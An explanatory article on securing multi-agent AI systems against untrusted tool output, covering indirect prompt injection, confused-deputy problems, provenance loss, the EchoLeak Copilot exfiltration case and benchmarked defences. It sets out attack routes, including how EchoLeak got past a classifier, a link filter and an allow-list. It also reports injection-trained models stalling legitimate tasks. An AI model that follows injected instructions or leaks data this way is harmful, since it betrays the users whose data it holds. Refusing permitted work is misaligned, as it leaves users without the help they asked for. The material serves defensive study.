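# Trust boundaries in multi-agent AI systems: untrusted tool output, tenant isolation and containment

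## What an agent trusts, and why it confuses data with instructions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a database query, an email account or a command line. The software around it runs the tool, and the model reads the result before producing its next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together, and each reads text that another has written. Some of that text originates with people who have no authority to direct the work, such as the sender of an unsolicited email, the owner of a web page or another customer of the same service.

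A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Programmers mostly know how to guard these boundaries in ordinary software. Agents are harder to guard because a language model receives both instructions and information as text, and whatever it reads at one step affects what it does at the next. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, describes how this happens. A user states an intent, a model turns it into proposed actions, tools carry out those actions on real files and accounts, and the outputs go back into the planning. The user's authority applies at every step, even though nobody fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

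### One turn of the loop

OpenAI (2025) published the exact text format behind its gpt-oss models, and its guide works through a question about the weather in San Francisco.

Before the user types anything, the application supplies two blocks of text. The system block gives the model its identity, the date and a setting for how much to reason. The developer block contains the application's own instructions (what most people call the system prompt) and describes the available tools, one of which returns the current weather for a given place. The user's question comes next. The model generates a line of private reasoning about needing the weather function, then writes a tool call. The call contains the function's name and the location in a structured form, followed by a marker that makes the software stop generating. The model has only written a request. The software around it reads the request,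 runs the function and gets back the result, which is sunny weather and a temperature of 20. It adds that result to the end of the transcript and gives the model the whole transcript again. The model's next output might be an answer for the user or another tool call.

A model's context window is the text it reads when it produces an output. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words that it processes as numbers. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives the role of the message's source. A weather report returned by a tool is in the same sequence as the developer's rules, after them. OpenAI ranks the roles in case their instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, the model's own messages and, last, tool output. But the model learned that ranking in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

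In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role markers count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text, so style outweighed the markers. The gardening test used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least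 role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

The weather function belonged to the application's developer. Many tools now come from somebody else, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A bookkeeping agent might connect to a bank's MCP server, find a tool that lists transactions, and call it. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, since public registries hold tens of thousands of MCP servers by independent authors. Even a tool's description is text from outside the application, and the model reads it before making any call.

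### Prompt injection, and why the SQL cure does not carry over

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. In direct injection, the user types the text, usually to get round the developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the system directly. Earlier work had assumed that the user was the attacker, but in indirect injection the user is typically the victim and may see nothing odd. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications of their own.

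David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives an example from hiring. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a list of requirements, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the piece in December 2025 for security staff who mistook prompt injection for SQL injection.

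SQL injection is an older case of software confusing data with instructions. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a line of SQL. The database receives a single string, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can make it read part of the name as a command. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the query with a gap where the name belongs, and the database works out the structure of the command from that alone. The name arrives separately, and the database treats it as a value whatever it contains.

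A language model has no such gap. It processes everything in its context window the same way, by predicting what comes next. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the data, train models to favour genuine instructions or scan for suspicious text, and each of these makes a successful attack less likely. David C objects that they all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

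Whether text is data or an instruction also depends on what the user asked for, and better engineering of the input would not change that. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked for a summary should treat the sentence as material to summarise, but an agent told to do what the document says should follow it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Devil is in the Context* to argue that no one can classify an injection by its wording alone. A programmer who writes a parameterised query knows beforehand which part is data. With an agent, this depends on the user's request at run time, and users quite often want an agent to follow a setup guide or work through a ticket.

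Knowing the source is of limited help. Many organisations treat internal email as trusted and external email as untrusted, which is sensible, but an insider can also send a malicious message. Chang and colleagues write that labelling a source as trusted does not authorise every instruction inside it. A system also can't simply ignore untrusted sources, because they often contain the information the task needs.

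### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. A program is a "confused deputy" when someone leads it to use its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the original account, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company also had the compiler collect statistics on language use and write them to a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were also in SYSX. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler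 had permission. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare later granted the extra permission. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare tried adding a way to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

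Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a particular resource and carries permission to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. Instead of typing a file name, the user passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and so has no way to direct the output there. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a file descriptor, which is similar to a capability in that it is a handle to one specific open file. The slides describe the compiler's problem as "too much ambient authority", meaning permissions that apply to whatever a program does, without the program having to name them.

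Capabilities work for the compiler because its code is fixed. Its author can find the lines that write statistics and debugging output, and attach the right capability to each. An agent chooses its next action by sampling text from a probability distribution, so it has no such lines to attach capabilities to. Every word in the context window, including a stranger's, can shift that distribution (hence the newer term "stochastic deputy"). Capabilities still prevent an agent from using a permission it does not hold, but they no longer guarantee that it uses each permission for the person who granted it. If an agent has one capability to read an inbox and another to send mail, both granted for good reasons, a planted message can induce it to use the two together on someone else's behalf.

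David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused. The damage is also hard to detect afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that has all of a developer's permissions and reads a hostile bug report. Every harmful step it then takes is an ordinary local action, and the logs show a series of legitimate-looking tool calls.

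### Three different failures

An agent that handles untrusted text can fail in at least three ways: it can follow injected instructions, accept false data as true, or return data to the wrong party. Prompt injection gets most of the attention, but a defence against one of these failures may not prevent another.

Believing false data needs no instruction at all. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A filter that hunts for commands will find none in the number 137. Over more than ten million trials the two researchers studied how models fold such reports into their answers, and they summarise the behaviour in a formula:

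p(y) ∝ q(y)^w · exp φ(y)

Here q(y) is the probability that the model gave to answer y before the report arrived, and p(y) is the probability afterwards. The term φ(y) is the boost that the report gives to the answer it proposes, and is zero for all other answers. The exponent w measures how much weight the model still gives its earlier view. An ideal reasoner would have w equal to 1. In nine open models, w ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the report came from a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, and every model had a lower w for the tool. Wrong answers also got a larger boost when they came from a tool. The models therefore trusted tools more than users as a source of facts, even though tool output may rank last as a source of instructions.

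How much a model trusts a piece of text depends on where the text claims to come from. Kawada and Kellis found that a user who mentions a calculator's result is more persuasive than one who states a belief, even without evidence that a calculator was used. Asking the model to check is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. On logic puzzles, the twelve models tested adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected in a separate test. These were open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

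False beliefs can also spread without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent shared by several users of a hospital database. One user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores that convention. Later, a colleague who means the calendar year asks for the same count and gets a wrong answer with no warning. The convention has become trusted state, which is information that later steps rely on without checking it again. Plans, approvals and summaries can become trusted state in the same way. In tests with GPT-4o, one user's harmless conventions changed between 57% and 71% of other users' results. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in a real office, but they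 do show that the agent did little to prevent it.

Returning data to the wrong party is a different kind of failure, because it can happen even when the instructions are genuine and the data true. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares one agent system and nobody is trying to steal anything. For instance, the human resources department may properly know about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from ten to eleven. The researchers labelled each fact for whether the task calls for it and for which users may see it, because a fact can pass either test and fail the other. Even the best models they tested could not reliably withhold unsuitable details or restrict facts to the people entitled to them.

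Deciding who counts as the wrong party requires four more terms, which an online accounting service can illustrate. A tenant is one of several customers who share a service but whose data must be kept separate, such as a bakery that uses the accounting service. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as the bakery's bookkeeper, who asks an agent to query a bill from the flour supplier. The bookkeeper's entitlement is everything the bookkeeper may access, including the bakery's invoices, bank statements and payroll. The task scope is the part of that entitlement that the current task needs, here the supplier's invoices and perhaps the matching payments.

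An ordinary access check should stop the agent from retrieving another firm's invoices, because that crosses the boundary between tenants. The same check may well allow the agent to paste the bakery's wage bill into the email to the supplier, because the bookkeeper is entitled to open the payroll and to send email. Only a check against the task scope would catch that disclosure.

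## Tracing untrusted output from one agent to the next

Suppose a software firm has two customers, Alder and Birch, and uses three agents to handle their support requests. The reading agent opens each ticket and summarises it. The planning agent takes the summary, looks up the customer's account and decides what to do. The acting agent issues refunds and sends email. Anyone at Alder or Birch can write a ticket, and so can a stranger who finds the support address. None of them can instruct the acting agent directly, so any influence they have over the firm's money or data has to pass through the reading and planning agents.

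### Listing sources, stores and actions

To secure this system, the firm should first list every source of text, every place the system stores text, and every action that text can influence. It would probably remember to include tickets and attachments among the sources, but it might overlook the company name a customer typed into the billing system, an error message from the refund service, or a tool description written by someone outside the firm. The stores include the ticket database, the queue of messages between agents, the notes on each customer, and the logs if an agent ever reads them.

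Chen and colleagues identify seven trust boundaries in agent systems, which can be used to trace untrusted output. The table shows how they apply to the support system.

| Boundary | Where it lies in the support system | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A support manager asks the planning agent to clear the backlog | Who may give instructions, and how much they leave open |
| Content and agent | Tickets, attachments and account data enter a context window | Everyone who can write any part of that text |
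| Planning and execution | A decision by the planning agent becomes a payment | Any check between the decision and the payment |
| Agent and tool | The acting agent calls the refund service | What the service can do beyond its description |
| Runtime and host | The agents' software runs on the firm's server | The files, passwords and network connections within reach |
| Memory and future sessions | The planning agent saves a note and reads it next month | Whose words the note rests on |
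| Supply chain and organisation | The firm installs a translation tool from a public registry | Who can change the tool after the firm approves it |

The firm needs two more rows, one for the handover from the reading agent to the planning agent and one for the division between Alder's data and Birch's. Chen and colleagues list one agent manipulating another as a type of failure, but none of the seven boundaries lies specifically between two agents or between two customers. The firm can't fill in these rows from published research. Of the 50 papers in the review, 17 deal with untrusted content reaching an agent and far fewer with what happens afterwards. None of the ten benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined tracks whether an action or a stored memory carries a verifiable source.

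For the list of actions, the same review names nine kinds of resource that an agent may affect: files, shell commands, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, stored memory and physical devices. One tool call can touch several of them. A refund, for example, uses the network and a stored credential and leaves a record that agents may read later.

UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* pair each untrusted source with a "dangerous sink", a tool that can change or disclose something. The slides advise the closest scrutiny for actions that leave the system and can't be reversed. For example, the firm cannot recall an email that sent Alder's invoices to Birch, although it may be able to recover a mistaken refund.

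The firm can then trace every path from a source to an action, even if the action comes months later. A ticket from January can affect a refund in June if the planning agent saved a note about it. Ranking the sources by danger is harder, because the ranking depends on the model. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared how often planted instructions succeeded depending on where they were placed. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendars. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 were more vulnerable to instructions in a repository's documentation than to those in its code and data files. A firm that switches models should therefore keep its map of the paths but discard any ranking it made for the old model.

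### How a ticket loses its origin

Suppose Birch writes in a ticket that the firm charged it twice for March and that the account manager has agreed to a refund. The writer may be lying or may have misread an invoice. The reading agent summarises the ticket as a duplicate charge for March with the account manager's agreement to a refund. The planning agent concludes from this summary that the firm owes Birch money, then approves a refund of a certain amount. The acting agent pays it and saves a note on Birch's account recording a refund for a duplicate charge. If Birch makes a similar claim in June, the planning agent will find a precedent in the firm's own records.

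No one looked at the invoice or asked the account manager. The summary dropped the words "Birch writes that", which were the only sign that the claim came from Birch, who stood to gain from it. The finding presented the claim as a fact about the firm's debts. The approval gave the acting agent an amount and no reason to doubt it, and the note made the claim appear to come from the firm itself.

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and who handled it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "provenance loss" for cases like Birch's, in which the claim remains but information about its contributor or derivation disappears. A later agent can read the claim but can't tell whether it is a customer's assertion or company policy. Checking the wording at that stage doesn't help, because the wording doesn't show where the claim came from.

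Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how often ordinary processing causes this loss. Each test began with a claim, marked as unverified, that an action was authorised. Summarisers and memory compressors (models that shorten notes for storage) then rewrote the claim, with no attacker involved. Two strong models judged whether the result still conveyed that the claim was unverified. The summarisers turned the claim into plain fact in 10% to 13% of outputs, and the compressors did so in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. On these figures, the riskiest moment for Birch's ticket is when an agent saves the note. The compressors were small open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a firm using a stronger model might lose the mark less often.

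Hu also gave such claims to models that had to approve or refuse risky actions. Some models were cautious when the claim was marked "unverified" but approved much more readily without the mark. Others approved almost everything either way. An explicit instruction to reject unverified authorisation helped some models, but others remained vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Hu concludes that software should carry the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, where a summariser cannot rephrase it.

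Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, a position paper, that the planning agent's approval does not by itself strengthen a claim. By their definition, a step strengthens a claim only if it brings in a new observation or applies a validated rule of inference. A query to the billing database would qualify, but a second model's opinion that the summary looks sound would not, because it adds no information about the invoice. They divide tools into ones that observe the world, ones that compute something from observations, and ones that generate text with a model. Common agent frameworks record the output of all three as a tool result, so they can give a model's guess the same standing as a database row.

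The distinction is useful but needs two qualifications. First, a reviewing model can catch an arithmetic error or a contradiction in the ticket, which is worth having even if it isn't evidence about Birch's invoice. Second, an observing tool may accurately return text written by a stranger. The ticket database is an observing tool in this scheme, and a query to it will accurately report that Birch's ticket claims a duplicate charge.

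An agent can also mistake repetition for evidence. By June, Birch's claim appears in a ticket, a summary and an account note, which an agent might count as three sources. Jiao (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested twelve models on a similar problem, using web pages that repeated one weak source in different words. Seven of the models treated the repetition as confirmation in 29% to 96% of 100 scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%. But when Jiao wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed their shared origin, two of the Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, also failed in most cases.

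In the support system, these losses create Hardy's confused deputy problem. The reading agent cannot issue payments, but its summary can cause one because the acting agent can issue them and accepts what it receives. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies the cause as implicit trust, in which a more privileged agent accepts a message from a less privileged one without verifying the authority behind it.

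### EchoLeak: a documented case

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract an organisation's private data by sending one email to an employee. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's documents and messages. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

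When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history for relevant material. The attacker had no account and could not query Copilot, but the mailbox held email from outside. If the search picked up the attacker's message, that message entered the same context window as the organisation's confidential documents.

Copilot got its authority from the employee, so it could read whatever the employee could read, and the email's instructions led it to use that access for the sender. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Everything in the context window was at risk, including earlier conversation, retrieved files, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

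The data left through Copilot's answer, since Copilot could not send email on its own. The answer contained a reference to an outside resource, which the employee's software loaded automatically, and the request for that resource carried the data. Microsoft had three controls in place: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links, and a list of approved sites from which the page could load content. The attack got past all three. It got past the approved list because a Microsoft service on it would pass requests on to other sites. A builder who lists only tools as actions would miss this route for data to leave, because Copilot appeared only to display text to its own user.

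The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to use Copilot: *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), lists occasional everyday use, such as asking it to summarise recent email, among the conditions for the attack.

According to their timeline, Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on June 11. Customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips the relevant kinds of link and image from incoming external content, and that organisations can now keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Ravia writes that before the fix, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

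Microsoft (2025) expects some injections to succeed whatever filters it uses, so it tries to block the resulting harm with fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. A rule against loading outside images, for instance, applies however persuasive the injected text is. But a fixed rule covers only the ways of leaking data that someone thought of. In EchoLeak, the link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and the list of approved sites included one that relayed requests.

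The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Much of the gap concerns a trust boundary, because Microsoft treated the flaw as reaching beyond the vulnerable component's authority and the US database did not.

Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak, so the case demonstrates a vulnerability in a widely used product, not an actual theft. Willison (2025), in a blog post titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen products. Microsoft's later advisory *CVE 2026 42824* covers another injection flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot, and its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*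 covers one more. Microsoft has fully mitigated both.

### Fourteen routes through six agents

EchoLeak involved a single assistant. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested how injected instructions enter and move through a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results. A retrieval agent read company filings, a code agent ran calculations, an analysis agent processed database records, and a compliance agent checked the output against regulations. The sixth was an output agent. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents processed, but none of the agents. Every agent had a system prompt with an instruction to reject unauthorised requests. An attempt succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope.

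The two researchers defined 14 routes and prepared 50 attempts for each. People with security experience wrote the first versions, templates varied the names and formatting, and the team revised attempts that failed against the system prompts. They ran all the attempts on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each route they reported the highest of the three success rates, so the results describe a worst case across models, not the performance of any one system.

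Injection through tool output succeeded most often, at 43%. Success rates varied by route: retrieved documents (48%), responses from outside services (44%), tool descriptions (42%) and altered data formats (38%). Attacks through messages between agents came next, at 31%. These used misleading responses from a compromised agent (36%), messages that imitated system text (34%), very long messages that crowded out the receiving agent's own instructions (28%) and improper requests for delegation (26%).

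Attempts to exploit the orchestrator's coordination succeeded 28% of the time. They made the orchestrator send tasks to the wrong agent (32%), corrupted the results it combined (28%) or stopped it from ending a compromised job (24%). Attacks through direct user input succeeded least often, at 19%. In the support system, Birch's ticket would enter as tool output and then pass between agents as a message.

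Tool output's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the next two categories are too close to rank reliably. With 50 attempts, a rate near 30% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and choosing the highest of three models pushes every figure up. Paul and Nandy also report that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable. However, their routes single out only four agents as targets, and include the compliance and output agents only in two routes aimed at any agent. The 67% may partly reflect this choice of targets.

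They then tested four defences, separately and together. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
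| Anomaly detection on messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The sanitiser is a filter that checks each message's structure and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions. The infrastructure enforces the role restrictions, so even a fully compromised retrieval agent cannot run code. The anomaly detector compares traffic with a graph of which agents should be writing to which. Most of the defences are effective at one boundary and add little protection elsewhere. Signing, for example, does not protect against untrusted tool output, because an agent reads that output before it writes anything to sign. Together, the defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the sanitiser's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%.

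Paul and Nandy give the overall success rate with all four defences as 4.2%, down from 31.2%. The second number follows from the table if each category counts in proportion to its routes (three, four, four and three). The first does not:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 14 = 3.2

The defences therefore did slightly better than the headline suggests. Other figures are harder to explain. If four routes have 50 attempts each, their average must be a multiple of 0.5%, and 1.2% is not close to one. Either the researchers ran tests they do not describe, or they averaged the results in some other way.

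A bigger reservation is that the team used the same fixed set of attacks against all four defences, after refining them to get past system prompts. An attacker who knew about the sanitiser would write different attacks. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this and cite a review in which adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence, succeeded more than 85% of the time.

### What a signed message proves

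The most striking result in the table is the fall from 31% to 2.8% when agents sign their messages. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. In Paul and Nandy's design, each message also carries a provenance record that names the originating agent, the task and the earlier contributors. Receivers verify the signature and quarantine anything unsigned. Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents poisoned responses, fake system messages and improper delegation because injected instructions cannot forge a signature.

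But an attacker who injects instructions doesn't need to forge anything. If Birch's ticket misleads the reading agent, that agent writes the misleading summary itself, and its software signs the summary like any other. The planning agent then receives a message that is authentic but wrong. Paul and Nandy define a poisoned response as one that comes from a compromised agent, in which case the signature will be valid.

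Signing is a more plausible defense against the other two routes. If a message imitates the firm's administrator but carries the reading agent's signature, software can reject it before the model reads it. Software can also refuse a request from an agent that has no right to delegate. Both checks need a rule about which agents may send which messages, and the signature only makes that rule enforceable.

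Paul and Nandy do not list very long messages among the attacks that signing stops, and these succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signing had reduced the success rate of the other three routes to zero, the category average would be 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. Something else, perhaps the provenance record, must have contributed, but they describe no check that would account for the lower figure.

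Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, make a much weaker claim for signatures, which is easier to defend. They explicitly put the prevention of prompt injection out of scope. If an attacker steers an agent's output and the system signs it, they write, the record faithfully attests to that output. They aim to help investigators after an incident, when agents from different organisations have worked on the same task.

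Suppose the support firm hires a payments company to run the acting agent. After a wrongful refund, investigators would want to know which company released the payment message and whether the support firm had delegated the task at all. Liu and Yu use separate evidence for each question. To show which company released the message, the software that runs the agent computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. It signs the hash along with the company's identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The model never holds the signing key and fills in none of these fields.

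Delegation is the harder part. A simple method has the payments company include a hash of the support firm's record in its own record:

previous hash = SHA-256(parent record)

The parent is the organisation that delegates. If somebody edits the parent's record or removes one from the middle of the chain, the SHA-256 hashes no longer match. But only the payments company signs the new record, so a thief who stole its key could name any organisation with a visible record as the parent, without that organisation's consent.

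Liu and Yu therefore require both organisations to sign one statement, τ, which contains the hash of the parent's record and the contents of the new one:

σ = (Sign_parent(τ), Sign_child(τ))

Someone with only the child's key cannot produce the first signature. The method fails if an attacker has both keys, if the signing software is compromised, or if anyone can register as a trusted organisation. It also requires the parent to be online, because the delegation stops if the second signature does not arrive.

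Producing the evidence added little delay. In 30 runs of a working system with a local language model, the average task took 813 milliseconds with both signatures and 771 without any evidence, and most of that time was spent generating text. In another test, the verifier rejected all 27,000 altered records. Liu and Yu present that result as a check on their code, not as proof of security, which seems right.

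### Records that travel with a claim

Signatures mainly help after something has gone wrong. A provenance record might also reduce errors before then, if agents pass it on and use it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims from a fact-checking dataset through five agents in a row. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each agent had to write a short "verified" summary for the next, although none had any way to verify the claims.

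Cao and Dou tested chains of agents with and without a record of each claim's support status, source, evidence and history. Without the record, the share of claims that kept their original meaning fell from 75% after the first agent to 63% after the fifth when all five used the same model. When each agent used a different model, the share fell from 94% to 31%. About 60% of that larger decline came at the fourth agent, so a single poor summariser can cause most of the loss. With the record, 97% of claims still had their original meaning at the end in the tests that used one model throughout.

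The agents did not always preserve the record itself. Depending on the stage, between 84% and 94% of outputs returned every field correctly, which is a good reason to have ordinary software carry the record instead of a model. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because agents with the record returned the claim in a fixed data format while the others wrote free text, and the format alone may have discouraged rewording. Although the record kept unsupported claims intact, Birch's claim could pass through all three agents unchanged and still be false.

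An agent may also have the right information and fail to use it. Jiao gave the worst-performing model in his test the full graph of which pages cited which, and it still treated repetition as confirmation in 22 of 30 scenarios. When he instead gave it the conclusion to draw from the graph, the failures disappeared. For the support system, this suggests that the planning agent should receive a plain statement that the only source for the duplicate charge is Birch's own ticket. The ticket's complete history may be of little use to the model, though it may help an investigator.

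*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a proposal for protecting stored memory, sets the record's initial origin by the channel on which data arrives, never by its content. An attacker can write anything in a ticket but cannot make the ticket arrive as an authenticated instruction from the firm. Under the proposal's rules, summarising untrusted text or passing it through a trusted tool doesn't make it more trusted. The proposal's main remaining weakness is a trusted tool that an attacker fully controls.

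Signatures can protect such a status once the system has assigned it. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), software attaches a signed "untrusted" label to risky content and blocks any critical tool call derived from it. The signature authenticates only the label, so the system doesn't treat a message as true because it is authentic. The support firm could label Birch's ticket as customer text on arrival and keep the label on the summary, the finding, the approval and the note. The software in front of the refund service could then use the label to hold the payment until someone had compared the ticket with the billing records for March.

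## What training, marking and filtering can do

The label on Birch's ticket works because ordinary software enforces it outside the agents. Many developers start with easier defenses that are meant to make the model resist injected instructions or to catch them before the model reads them. The support firm could switch to a better-trained model, mark each ticket as untrusted, or put a filter in front of the reading agent, all without changing the rest of the system.

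### What each defence changes and costs

Developers can train a model to resist instructions in injected text. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed teaching models an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of sources like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers can train on examples that pair injected text with the right response. They can also use preference optimisation, which takes two responses to the same injected text and trains the model to favour the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. SecAlign++, a recent method for open models, uses preference optimisation.

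Marking changes what the model reads. Spotlighting, another idea from 2024, adds marks that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model what the marks mean. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each piece of untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting and a product called Prompt Shields among Microsoft's current defences.

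Filtering adds a classifier in front of the model. The classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks, and the software blocks whatever it flags.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compares all of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert it. The table shows results for two open models, Gemma-4-12B and the more resistant Qwen3.8-27B.

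| Defence | Gemma: tasks done, no attack | Gemma: tasks done under attack | Gemma: attacks that worked | Qwen: tasks done, no attack | Qwen: tasks done under attack | Qwen: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 3.8% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 89.7% | 85.4% | 0.9% |
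| PromptGuard 2 (a filter) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 88.7% | 58.6% | 2.7% |
| SecAlign++ (training) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% |

Marking takes almost no effort to add, but its value depends on the model. Spotlighting did not help Gemma, but on Qwen it stopped most of the remaining attacks without reducing ordinary performance. Sandwiching cut Gemma's score from 57% to 33% on a separate test of multi-turn tool calls without attacks.

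The filter stopped more than half of the attacks on Gemma, but the agent then finished far fewer tasks while under attack, probably because blocking a poisoned document also blocks whatever the task needed from it. The attack success rate alone doesn't show this loss, since an agent that does less also gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

Training worked best on Gemma but lowered ordinary performance by seven points. More training can lower performance much further. On a third model, Nemotron, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training cut the attack success rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but its score on a test of basic Python programming fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

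### When the task depends on an instruction in tool output

Models trained to resist injection sometimes leave tasks unfinished. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to change an account password, and the service emailed a verification code. The original model fetched the code and made the change. A model trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish the job without help. In another example, a tool returned a message saying that a course could not open for enrolment until somebody published its syllabus. The original model published it, while the SecAlign++ model asked the user whether to do so.

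This could easily happen at the support firm. If the refund service replies that a newer invoice has replaced the one in the request, the acting agent should resubmit with the new number. An agent that treats tool output only as information and never acts on its guidance would leave Birch unpaid.

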